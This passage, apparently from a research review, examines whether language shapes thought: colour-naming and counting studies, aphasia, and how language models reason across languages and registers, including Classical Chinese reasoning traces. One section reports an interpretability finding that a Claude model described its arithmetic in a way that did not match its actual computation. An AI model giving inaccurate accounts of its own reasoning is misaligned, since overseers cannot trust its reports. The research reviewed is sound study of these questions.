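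Martinovic and colleagues also found that the Russian boundary between the two blues moved easily. When participants saw dark blues more often than light ones, they started to call some intermediate shades *goluboy*. The boundary between blue and green did not shift this way. So Russian grammar and vocabulary may require speakers to choose between two blues without fixing the line between them, and an experiment that assumes a fixed line could easily miss a small effect.

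Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner have narrowed the wider claim about colour categories in a series of experiments since 2011. They found that people are no better at detecting small colour differences at a category boundary than elsewhere. People may still respond faster to a clearly visible difference if it crosses a boundary. This advantage depended on practice, since an inexperienced group showed it consistently and a trained, faster group did not. Witzel and Gegenfurtner call the effect categorical facilitation, to distinguish it from a change in what people can see. They and several other groups failed to replicate reports that category effects are stronger in the right half of the visual field, which sends its signals to the side of the brain where most people process language.

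Defenders of these effects reply that the effects should depend on the task. *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025), a review of 72 experimental papers on colour and language, discusses the psychologist Gary Lupyan's version of this reply, the label-feedback hypothesis. According to Lupyan, seeing a green object activates the word "green", which strengthens the features typical of green things and temporarily makes different greens seem more alike. The word has more influence when people expect the category to be useful and when what they see is ambiguous, and less when they can respond directly to the colour.

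That fits the results with trained participants, but it could be used to excuse almost any failed replication unless researchers say beforehand which tasks should show the effect. Some results also go against the simple version. Kapelle and Flecken describe an experiment in which speakers of both Lithuanian and Norwegian did a colour task with verbal interference. Lithuanian has two words for blue and Norwegian has one. Participants were faster across the Lithuanian boundary when the interfering words were in Lithuanian, but not when they were in Norwegian. If interference works by blocking colour names, Lithuanian words should have weakened the effect, but they may instead have made Lithuanian more active.

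Learning a word might also have a lasting effect. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) simulated twelve brain areas involved in language, vision and movement. They first exposed 16 networks to two shades of blue, then trained one copy of each network with one label for both shades and another with a label for each. Sharing a label made the networks' responses to the two shades more alike, and separate labels made them more distinct. Because the copies differed only in their labels, this comparison isolates the effect of labels better than any between Russian and English speakers. It shows that labels can change how a network built for the purpose represents colours, but the digit-rehearsal results suggest that people depend more on using the words at the time.

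Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 verbal interference studies, on tasks ranging from memory and mental arithmetic to navigation. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember or sort things that are easy to name, remind themselves what to do next, and keep track of intermediate results. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about detailed visual patterns or things that are hard to name, or with working out what other people believe. A task can therefore involve difficult reasoning and still depend very little on inner speech.

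### Categories that fill in for weak evidence

Lupyan's point about ambiguity can be made precise. Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, treat remembering a colour as an inference from two sources. One is a memory of the particular shade, which is accurate on average but noisy. The other is the category the person put it in, such as "green", which has a typical shade at its centre. The best estimate of the original colour is a weighted average:

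estimate = [σc² / (σc² + σm²)] × memory + [σm² / (σc² + σm²)] × category centre

Here σm² is the variance of the memory (how noisy it is), and σc² is the variance of the category (how widely its shades are spread). The second fraction, the weight on the category, is larger when the memory is noisier and when the category is narrower.

Suppose that hues run along a scale from 0 to 100. Someone sees a colour at 40 that belongs to a category centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If the standard deviation of the memory is 5, the variances are 25 and 100, and the weight on the category is 25/125, or 0.2. The estimate is then

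0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44

If the standard deviation of the memory doubles to 10, its variance rises to 100 and the weight on the category becomes 100/200, or 0.5. The estimate moves to 50, halfway to the centre. (Doubling the variance instead would raise the weight to one third.)

When colours really are spread around the centre as the category implies, relying on the category reduces the expected squared error from σm², the error from using memory alone, to σm²σc² / (σm² + σc²). In the example, it falls from 25 to 20 with the clearer memory and from 100 to 50 with the noisier one. But for a colour at 40, which is unusual for its category, relying on the category raises the expected squared error from 25 to 32 with the clearer memory and from 100 to 125 with the noisier one.

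Cibelli and colleagues tested the model on English speakers, who recreated colours either while looking at them or after a short delay. Their errors were larger after the delay. A version of the model with both "green" and "blue" as categories fitted these errors better than versions with one category or none.

They then tested the model on earlier experiments with speakers of English, Berinmo (spoken in Papua New Guinea) and Himba (spoken in Namibia). Berinmo and Himba have no boundary between green and blue, but they have one within the range that English speakers call green. Participants saw a colour, then had to pick it out from a pair. They did better when the two colours had different names in their own language. The model reproduced this effect, and it fitted each group's results better when it used that group's own categories. For the Berinmo results, for example, the mean squared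 error was 0.0017 with Berinmo categories and 0.0080 with English ones.

When people chose between two colours from the same category, they were better at recognising the one they had seen if it was the more typical of the two. The model also predicts this result, because in the model a remembered colour drifts toward the centre of its category. That drift moves the memory away from the alternative if the original was the more typical colour, and toward the alternative if it was the less typical one. Differences in how easy the colours are to see cannot explain the asymmetry, because only the order of presentation changes.

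These fits are encouraging, but Cibelli and colleagues chose the noise level that best matched the results and, for the comparisons between languages, rescaled the model's output to match the range of the observed scores. The model therefore predicts which pairs should be easier, but not by how much.

It could also explain why some replications failed. When participants can see a colour clearly, they may put too little weight on its category for researchers to detect. Researchers can test this explanation by varying the delay or blurring the colours, which makes it a better defence than a general appeal to context. It fits Martinovic and colleagues' results well, since their colours stayed in view. Winawer and colleagues' colours also stayed in view, but they found an effect only when the colours were hard to tell apart.

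### Words as tools

In the colour experiments, speakers of every language could do the task. The strongest evidence that people without certain words can't do something comes from counting. The Pirahã, a small group in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no exact number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã speakers to describe sets of objects as the number rose from one to ten and then fell back to one. The speakers used *hói*, which earlier researchers had translated as "one", for a single object when the number was rising, but for as many as six when it was falling.

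Frank and colleagues then asked Pirahã speakers to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread. When the spools were in a visible row, participants could put one balloon beside each spool and were almost always right, even for larger sets. When the experimenters hid the spools or dropped objects into a can one at a time, participants' errors grew with the number of objects, as errors do when people estimate. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words help people keep track of exact quantities across time and space, but do not create the idea of an exact match.

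Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed the first half of this in 2012. They repeated the visible matching task in another village, where participants made errors with more than three objects. They suggested that the people Frank and colleagues tested had benefited from earlier lessons with invented number words. If so, even lining up two equal sets might depend partly on having learned to count. Both teams agree that Pirahã speakers have difficulty when they have to remember the quantity.

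The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in schooling, trade and many other ways. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, reduced this problem by studying 30 adults from a single group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. They gave participants a matching task and estimated the number at which each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones. That number was within the person's counting range.

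This is better evidence than a correlation between counting and test scores, because it links the point where a person's accuracy drops to the number words that person knows. But it doesn't separate the effect of knowing the words from the effect of practice using them. Someone who often deals with exact quantities has more reason both to learn to count and to develop other ways of keeping track.

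In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional sign language, although they used money and lived among people who count. They communicated numbers with their fingers but did not reliably show the right number for sets larger than three. Living in a culture with numbers was evidently not enough for them to learn to do this. In 2012, Frank and colleagues showed that English speakers also estimated when they had to do a verbal task while matching quantities. People who know how to count can temporarily lose the benefit of number words when they cannot use them.

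The counting results are therefore the nearest human equivalent of the strong claim, but the limit is narrow. It affects people when they have to keep track of exact quantities above about four, and it probably isn't permanent, because someone who learns the number words and how to use them can overcome it. The person lacks a teachable method, which makes number words more like a tool than a style of speaking.

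### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, is evidence against a more general dependence on words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, reason about causes and work out what others believe. If these abilities needed language, people who lost it should lose them too.

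One of the clearest cases is a 2005 experiment by Rosemary Varley and colleagues. Three men with severe aphasia could not reliably use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but they could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters in a similar way, and calculations with brackets. Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same separation, since the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little, if at all, during arithmetic or logic puzzles.

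This can be reconciled with the evidence from the Pirahã and the Tsimane' if people need number symbols to learn exact arithmetic but can later calculate without the brain's language areas. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic long before their strokes, and they could still read and write digits. The two sets of results also share researchers, since Fedorenko and Gibson worked on the 2008 Pirahã experiment and Gibson and Piantadosi worked on the Tsimane' one.

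For the same reason, we can't learn from aphasia how well people would reason if they had never had language. We also can't conclude from it that losing language leaves thinking unimpaired. In 2013, Lupyan and Daniel Mirman found that people with aphasia had particular trouble picking out objects by a single shared feature, such as being red, and less trouble picking out members of a richer category, such as farm animals. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that people with more severe language problems did worse on a card-sorting test that required them to discover the rule. Healthy people also did worse on it under verbal interference, so damage to neighbouring parts of the brain is unlikely to explain the whole deficit.

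The cases of preserved reasoning are better evidence on whether people can reason at all without language, because one clear success shows that it is possible. The deficits are more relevant to how much harder reasoning becomes. Together they suggest that words often make reasoning easier, especially when someone has to isolate one feature or keep track of a rule, but that much human reasoning is possible without them.

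### Predictions for a model

If assistant style works like silent speech in the Russian-blues experiment, it affects reasoning only through the words a model writes while working on a problem. Changing the style of those words should then remove the difference in reasoning between the assistant and a control model, even if the final answer stays formal. If the difference remains when both models answer without writing out any steps, training has probably changed something more lasting than the words used at the time. This prediction assumes that a model does some of its reasoning in the steps it writes, which needs separate evidence.

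If style works like a colour category, it should matter most when a problem gives few clues about how to solve it. Suppose style training reduces a model's initial probability of choosing an unusual method from 50% to 5%. With no clues, the untrained model chooses the method ten times as often. If the problem contains a clue that is 1,000 times as likely when the unusual method is the right one, Bayes' rule raises the probabilities to 99.9% for the untrained model and 98.1% for the trained one. A test containing only problems with strong clues could therefore miss a large change in the model's habits. The colour model also predicts that the trained model will do better on typical problems and worse on unusual ones, so an average over both could hide the effect.

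If style works like number words, it should impair reasoning only on problems too large to handle without a particular notation. Ordinary assistant training doesn't remove number words, but a style that discouraged tallies, tables or intermediate equations could make a model lose track of long calculations, much as the Tsimane' participants did beyond the numbers they could count to. Allowing the notation again should restore the ability. Supporting the strong claim would require a model that could no longer use the notation even when asked to and given examples.

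Evidence from aphasia, by contrast, suggests that a large change in language can leave reasoning intact. This applies to a language model only if the model also handles language and reasoning separately. In people, the separation depends partly on different areas of the brain, but the same training updates can alter both a model's wording and its reasoning steps. Researchers therefore have to measure how much one can change without the other.

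## How much of a model's reasoning is carried by its words

Whorf's argument depends on the premise that people think, at least partly, in the language they speak. Psychologists test this premise indirectly, for example by occupying people's inner speech with a second task. In a language model, researchers can forbid written steps and can record and change the numbers inside the network. A model can reason both silently, while computing its next token, and by writing down a result and then using that text as input.

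### Inside one pass and across written tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes the result. The top layer's output vector determines the score of each possible next token. This computation is called a forward pass.

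Each layer can use only what lower layers have produced for the same token or earlier ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another within one forward pass. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that both theory and experiments support such a limit, and that a model with too few layers for a question completes only the first part of the chain of steps.

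Writing gets around the limit. Suppose that a simplified network can do two operations in sequence per pass. The problem is to start with 4, add 5, multiply by 3, subtract 7, multiply by 2, add 2 and divide by 6. If the network has to answer at once, it runs out of layers at 27. If it writes "27", that number enters the bottom layer as input, and the next pass gets to 20 and then 40. If it writes "40", the next pass gets to 42 and then to the answer, 7. A network that can do d operations per pass and writes down w intermediate results can do

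d × (w + 1)

operations in sequence. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about d: a model that takes two silent steps for each written one could in principle reason twice as deep as a model that takes one.

This calculation works equally well whether the network writes "so that's 27" or "The resulting product is 27", because both state the intermediate result. A style could therefore keep a model from reaching the answer if it discourages writing intermediate results, but changing only the words around them should do little harm in this way.

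The limit applies only to steps that have to happen in order. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 in a single pass. One pathway estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to do sums and to explain them through separate processes. A model's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to how it reached an answer when it didn't write out its steps.

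The same model could also take reasoning steps in sequence without writing them out. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas internally before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

Greenblatt (2026) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that recent models can solve more hard problems without written reasoning than older models could. On two-step questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. The models did better when they had to recall several facts independently and add them up, which is consistent with a limit on how many steps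 they can do in sequence. Recalling the facts was also part of the difficulty, because Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of four-step questions right when the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them.

Smaller models can do much less. *Physics of Language Models* tested models that answered almost every direct question about a person's birth year. When they first had to identify an intermediate person, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy, and most of the other models were close to random guessing.

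Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when Greenblatt added filler, a list of numbers from 1 to 300, after the question, and 46% without it. The numbers had nothing to do with the question, so they probably helped by giving the network more tokens to compute with. A wordier style could improve a model's accuracy for the same reason, even if the content of its reasoning stayed the same.

### Meaning in the middle layers

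Silent reasoning could still depend on language if the vectors inside the network closely followed the wording of the text. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a copy of the network that is easier to interpret because its 30 million units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. With this copy, they traced which features influenced the answer, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

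The three prompts activated many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, while separate features represented the language. The researchers could change each of these independently. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the size features with heat features, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

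Researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English was still the default language of output.

These experiments have limits. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the synonym edit worked only when they raised activity well above its natural strength. The copy also doesn't explain attention, which carried the key link from "opposite" to "large". The languages share a good deal of the computation, but not all of it. Of 27 features that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all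 three.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found a similar pattern in other models, where sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar vectors in the middle layers. Converting those vectors directly into words tended to produce words from the language that dominated the model's training data. This could mean that models translate everything into English to process it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared circuits appeared even when no language dominated, so they don't depend on English. The researchers could also switch the output language by changing a small set of features in the final layers, which suggests that a model can settle some of its wording late.

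Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, gave four open models 64 sentences, covering eight topics in each of eight languages. In the middle layers, the models represented sentences on the same topic in different languages more similarly than sentences on different topics in the same language. Ng concludes that thought and language are "cleanly separated", but in Qwen3.5-27B, sharing a topic increased similarity only slightly more than sharing a language did. Average similarity was 0.902 for sentences that shared only a topic, 0.891 for those that shared only a language, and 0.829 for those that shared neither. If these averages include the outer layers, the separation may be sharper in the middle layers alone. Ng acknowledges that grouping sentences by meaning doesn't establish that models reason identically in every language.

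Results from a different method suggest a larger role for words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies internal patterns that make Claude more likely to write a particular word later. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

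This is the reverse of cases of aphasia in which people lose language but can still reason. It shows that a model can produce fluent text without the mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model can reason without anything like words. However, the method searches for patterns linked to words, so it would miss reasoning that doesn't involve them. It also mainly captures concepts that correspond to a single token.

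Even if silent reasoning does use these patterns, they have little in common with a style. A pattern for "spider" has no sentence structure or layout, which account for much of what makes the assistant style distinctive. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The pattern it used to reason about the language was separate from whatever controlled the language it wrote in.

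These experiments compared languages rather than registers. Formal and casual English share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model might represent them even more similarly than it does two languages. But register also carries information about who is writing and for whom, which a model may treat as part of the meaning. A casually worded problem could lead it to predict the methods a casual writer would use.

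### Causal chains in Chinese and English

Some of a model's internal processing depends on the language of the text. For *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short causal chains in matching Chinese and English versions. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model must give the final result of the toaster heating. A reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

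Wang and colleagues measured how much attention a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, gave to each part of the sentence. In Chinese, it gave more attention to subjects and to words such as "once" and "if". In English, it gave more to verbs and to words such as "then" and "therefore". On reversed chains, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points in English and by more than 14 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues argue that Chinese usually puts causes first and that the model applied this order rigidly, treating whatever came first as the cause.

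The results for their other models, given here as percentages of correct answers, do not support a general effect on accuracy.

| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
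| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.0 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |

Only Qwen1.5-1.8B and Mistral-7B did worse on the reversed Chinese chains, while the four larger Qwen models did slightly better. Yet attention in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted markedly between forward and reversed chains, especially in Chinese. A model can therefore distribute its attention differently without losing accuracy, so a shift in attention alone is not evidence of a limit on reasoning.

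The materials also contain unnatural wording, a problem raised in the dispute over Bloom's Bier story. "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts" is not grammatical English, and Wang and colleagues say that the reversed construction is rare in Chinese. The small model may have had trouble reading an unfamiliar sentence pattern rather than reasoning in Chinese.

When the small model answered correctly in both languages, its vectors at the end of the chain were similar. This fits the other evidence for shared meaning but adds little to it, because Wang and colleagues compared only versions of the same chain. Without unrelated chains as a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the similarity comes from shared meaning.

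### Styling the answer and styling the working

If a model writes working before its answer, the probability of a given answer is a sum over all the workings it might write:

P(answer | question) = sum over workings of P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

A style imposed only on the final answer has less opportunity to affect a model's reasoning than one imposed on the working, because it can change only how accurately the model reports the result it reached. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a model's workings reach the right result and that it reports its result correctly 99% of the time. Ignoring errors that happen to produce the right answer, its accuracy is about 79%. If a new answer style makes it misreport results three times as often, accuracy falls to about 78%. If instead a new style for the working means that only 60% of workings reach the right result,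 accuracy falls to about 59%.

The same network writes both the working and the answer, so training on answers can also change how it writes the working. A model may also prepare for later words before it reaches them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before that line began. When they activated a different word at that point, the model built the line toward that word instead. They found such planning in about half the poems they examined. A line of verse is much shorter than a page of working, so this shows only that the form of later text can affect what comes before it.

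*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper on the word-linked patterns, describes an experiment closer to this report's question, which trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the patterns that the training had added largely reversed the improvement. Training the model on what it would write if asked had therefore changed its silent processing. However, this training taught principles, and training that changes a model's style might not have the same effect.

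The risk of training a model's working into the assistant style also depends on how close the working already is to the assistant register. No published study seems to have compared the two using Biber's features. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the working drift away from the register, while fine-tuning on examples of polished working could keep it close. A fair comparison would use working and answers from the same model on the same problems, since mathematical writing differs from essays no matter who writes it. It would also need the raw working, because some developers show users only a rewritten summary.

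Changing the style of a model's working may be difficult. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that leading models are poor at following instructions about how to write their working. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at following them. An experimenter who asks for casual working therefore has to check that the model complied, because unchanged accuracy may otherwise mean only that it ignored the request.

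## What happens when reasoning must be written in a set language or register

Models often don't follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, so researchers who want to vary its style usually have to force the change. They can fine-tune a model on reasoning in the new style, write the first words of its reasoning, block some of its tokens, or reward one language during training. Most of these experiments have changed the language, but Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, changed the register by training a model to reason in Classical Chinese.

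### Reasoning in Classical Chinese

Classical Chinese, or *wenyan*, was the standard written language of China until the early twentieth century. It leaves out many of the connecting words that modern Chinese uses, so a model might fit the same reasoning into fewer tokens.

Li and Zhou started with 10,000 questions that came with answers and long reasoning in modern Chinese. They instructed Qwen3.5-397B to rewrite only the reasoning in Classical Chinese, keeping every key step in the original order and dropping filler, repetition and checks that added nothing. This cut the average length from 1,458 characters to 421. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on the rewritten examples.

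Shorter reasoning might help in any register, so the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same examples rewritten in equally plain but terse modern Chinese. They trained a further copy on long reasoning in modern Chinese. They tested all the models on 588 Chinese multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects and varied how many tokens a model could write before it was cut off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each limit.

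| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4 | 32.3 | 50.9 | 58.8 |
| Original, asked to be concise | 13.4 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
| Trained on long modern Chinese | 37.1 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Trained on terse modern Chinese | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Trained on Classical Chinese | 52.9 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Related model answering without working | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 41.5 |

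At the tightest limit, training on Classical Chinese raised accuracy by 41.5 percentage points and training on terse modern Chinese raised it by 40.8, so nearly all of the gain came from brevity. The original model left 87.5% of the questions unanswered, mostly because it was still writing out its reasoning when it reached the limit. The model trained on terse modern Chinese left 3.1% unanswered, and the one trained on Classical Chinese left 7.5%.

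### Thirteen questions

The Classical model's advantage over the terse modern one is small when counted in questions. At 1,024 tokens it got about 311 right and the terse modern model 307, a difference of four. At 6,144 tokens the totals were about 327 and 314, a difference of 13. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

588 × √(0.534 × 0.466 / 588 + 0.556 × 0.444 / 588) ≈ 17 questions

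so a gap of 13 could easily be chance.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are D of these, the standard error of the difference is about √D, and a gap of 13 is statistically significant only if D is 43 or less. The published results by subject show that D is at least 29. For example, the Classical model got five more law questions right and five fewer psychology questions, which cancel out in the overall total but still count toward D. There must also be disagreements within subjects that don't show up in the subject totals. If D were 100, the standard error would be 10 questions and the advantage would not be significant.

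There are two other reasons to doubt that the register itself helped. At the highest limit, the Classical model wrote 468 tokens per question, about 1.7 times the terse modern model's 274, so it had more room to work things out. Li and Zhou also trained six more versions on Classical Chinese, using different models or instructions for the rewriting. At 6,144 tokens, the seven Classical versions scored between 51.0% and 55.6%, averaging 53.3%, while the terse modern model scored 53.4%. How the examples were rewritten seems to have mattered more than whether the result was Classical Chinese.

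Li and Zhou similarly claim only that Classical Chinese is one workable compact register. They say that on some benchmarks, the choice of rewriting model and style can affect results more than register does.

### The loss when there is room to finish

At 6,144 tokens the original model overtook every fine-tuned one. The loss can't be put down to an unfamiliar register, because the model trained on long modern Chinese lost 5.1 points, while the Classical model lost 3.2. Both wrote their working in Chinese, but only the Classical model had changed register. A more likely cause is the fine-tuning itself, since learning to imitate another model's text can damage abilities unrelated to its style.

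The true gap may be larger than the scores show. Even at 6,144 tokens, the original model gave no answer to 14.3% of the questions. It was right on about 69% of those it answered, compared with 56% for the Classical model. The unanswered questions were probably harder than average, but any that the original model solved with more tokens would increase its lead.

On C-Eval, a second benchmark of Chinese exam questions, the original model also came first and the Classical model second at 6,144 tokens. The original model scored 79.3%, and the fine-tuned models scored between 73.0% and 74.7%. On a third benchmark, AGIEval-CN, the original model came last with 35.9%, behind terse modern at 49.8%, Classical at 51.3% and long modern at 53.0%. The original model took more than three and a half hours on that test and the Classical model took 11 minutes, so the original may still have been running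 out of tokens. The original model was ahead on the test's mathematics questions, with 85.2% against 76.6% for Classical and 70.7% for terse modern.

Mathematics also stands out in the main test. Of 68 questions, the original model got 57 right and the long modern model 56, but the Classical model got 49 and the terse modern model 48. Terse working went with lower scores in both registers, as we would expect if shortening the examples had removed intermediate results that the model needed to write down. In law, by contrast, the long modern model got only three of 48 questions right, while the original got 13 and the Classical model 15. The average combines these different effects, so it does not show the apparent drop in accuracy from terse working in mathematics.

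### Rewriting that changes the steps

A fair test of register would change the wording but keep every inference. Li and Zhou asked another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to check 40 of the Classical rewrites against the originals. It passed 27, found minor problems in 11, and found major problems in two. In both major cases, the rewriting had turned exploratory reasoning into a much more direct argument.

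One test question, which asks for the speed needed to escape a planet's gravity, shows how this can affect what a model learns. The model trained on long modern Chinese first recalled that escape speed is √2 times orbital speed, then checked this by setting kinetic energy equal to the energy needed to escape. The two terse models, one trained on modern Chinese and one on Classical, both went straight to the energy calculation despite their different registers. All three answers were correct, but the long one included an extra reasoning path.

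*StyleBench* (2025) tested 15 open models with five reasoning formats, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning, formats that explore several approaches, and formats that use very short notes. No format was best on every task. Exploring several approaches worked well on open-ended problems, but only in large models, while short notes saved many tokens on well-defined tasks. Small models often failed to follow the requested format and guessed. Telling a model to explore alternatives changes which inferences it makes, so these results are mainly evidence about methods of reasoning and provide little evidence about register.

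At 6,144 tokens, asking the original model to be concise lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 47.5%, below every fine-tuned model in the table that wrote out its working. Asking for a style can therefore do more harm than training a model to use it, and a researcher who used only the prompt could easily overestimate how much terse reasoning lowers accuracy.

### Forcing the user's language

Experiments on language have found larger losses. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on mathematics and science problems in 11 languages. The models often ignored a standard prompt telling them which language to think in. When told to think in French, one 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) nearly always thought in English. Qi and colleagues then began the model's reasoning for it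 with a sentence in the required language, saying that it would think in that language as requested.

This worked, but accuracy on hard problems fell. The table shows the average over all 11 languages for the two largest models. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MGSM has grade-school math problems.

| Model and test | Working in the requested language, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
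|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B, GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B, MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The distilled model lost a third of its correct answers on the competition problems and none on the easy ones. But it already used the requested language for 94% of the easy problems, so the added sentence could change the language on only a few of them. The easy problems therefore show that the model can do simple mathematics in many languages, but not that switching language leaves its accuracy on easy problems unchanged.

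Starting a model's reasoning with a sentence it would not have written might also disrupt that reasoning in any language. This can't fully explain the lower accuracy in languages other than English, because reasoning in English was still more accurate when Qi and colleagues started it the same way.

They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 mathematics solutions translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. With 100 examples, the model used Thai or Telugu almost every time it was asked to, and Japanese about 80% of the time. However, its accuracy stayed well below that of the model without this training, and 250 examples helped only slightly. Learning to write in a language evidently took much less training than learning to reason well in it. The accuracy loss was measured for one kind of light retraining, and it doesn't establish that the model lost access to any reasoning,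 since it could still be allowed to work in English.

### Blocking whole scripts

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. At each step of the model's reasoning, they blocked every token in a forbidden script, so the model could write only in Latin letters, for example, or only in Chinese characters. The restriction ended when the model began its answer.

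The problems were logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave from what two to eight inhabitants say. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script only | Latin letters only | Chinese characters only |
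|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

Forcing models to work on Hindi puzzles in Hindi's own script nearly eliminated correct answers, while forcing them to use Latin letters raised accuracy from 35%, the unrestricted score, to 59%. The models could therefore solve many more of these puzzles than the unrestricted score suggested, but they did not reliably choose the language in which they could do so. The Hindi-script result alone would have looked like strong evidence that they lacked the ability.

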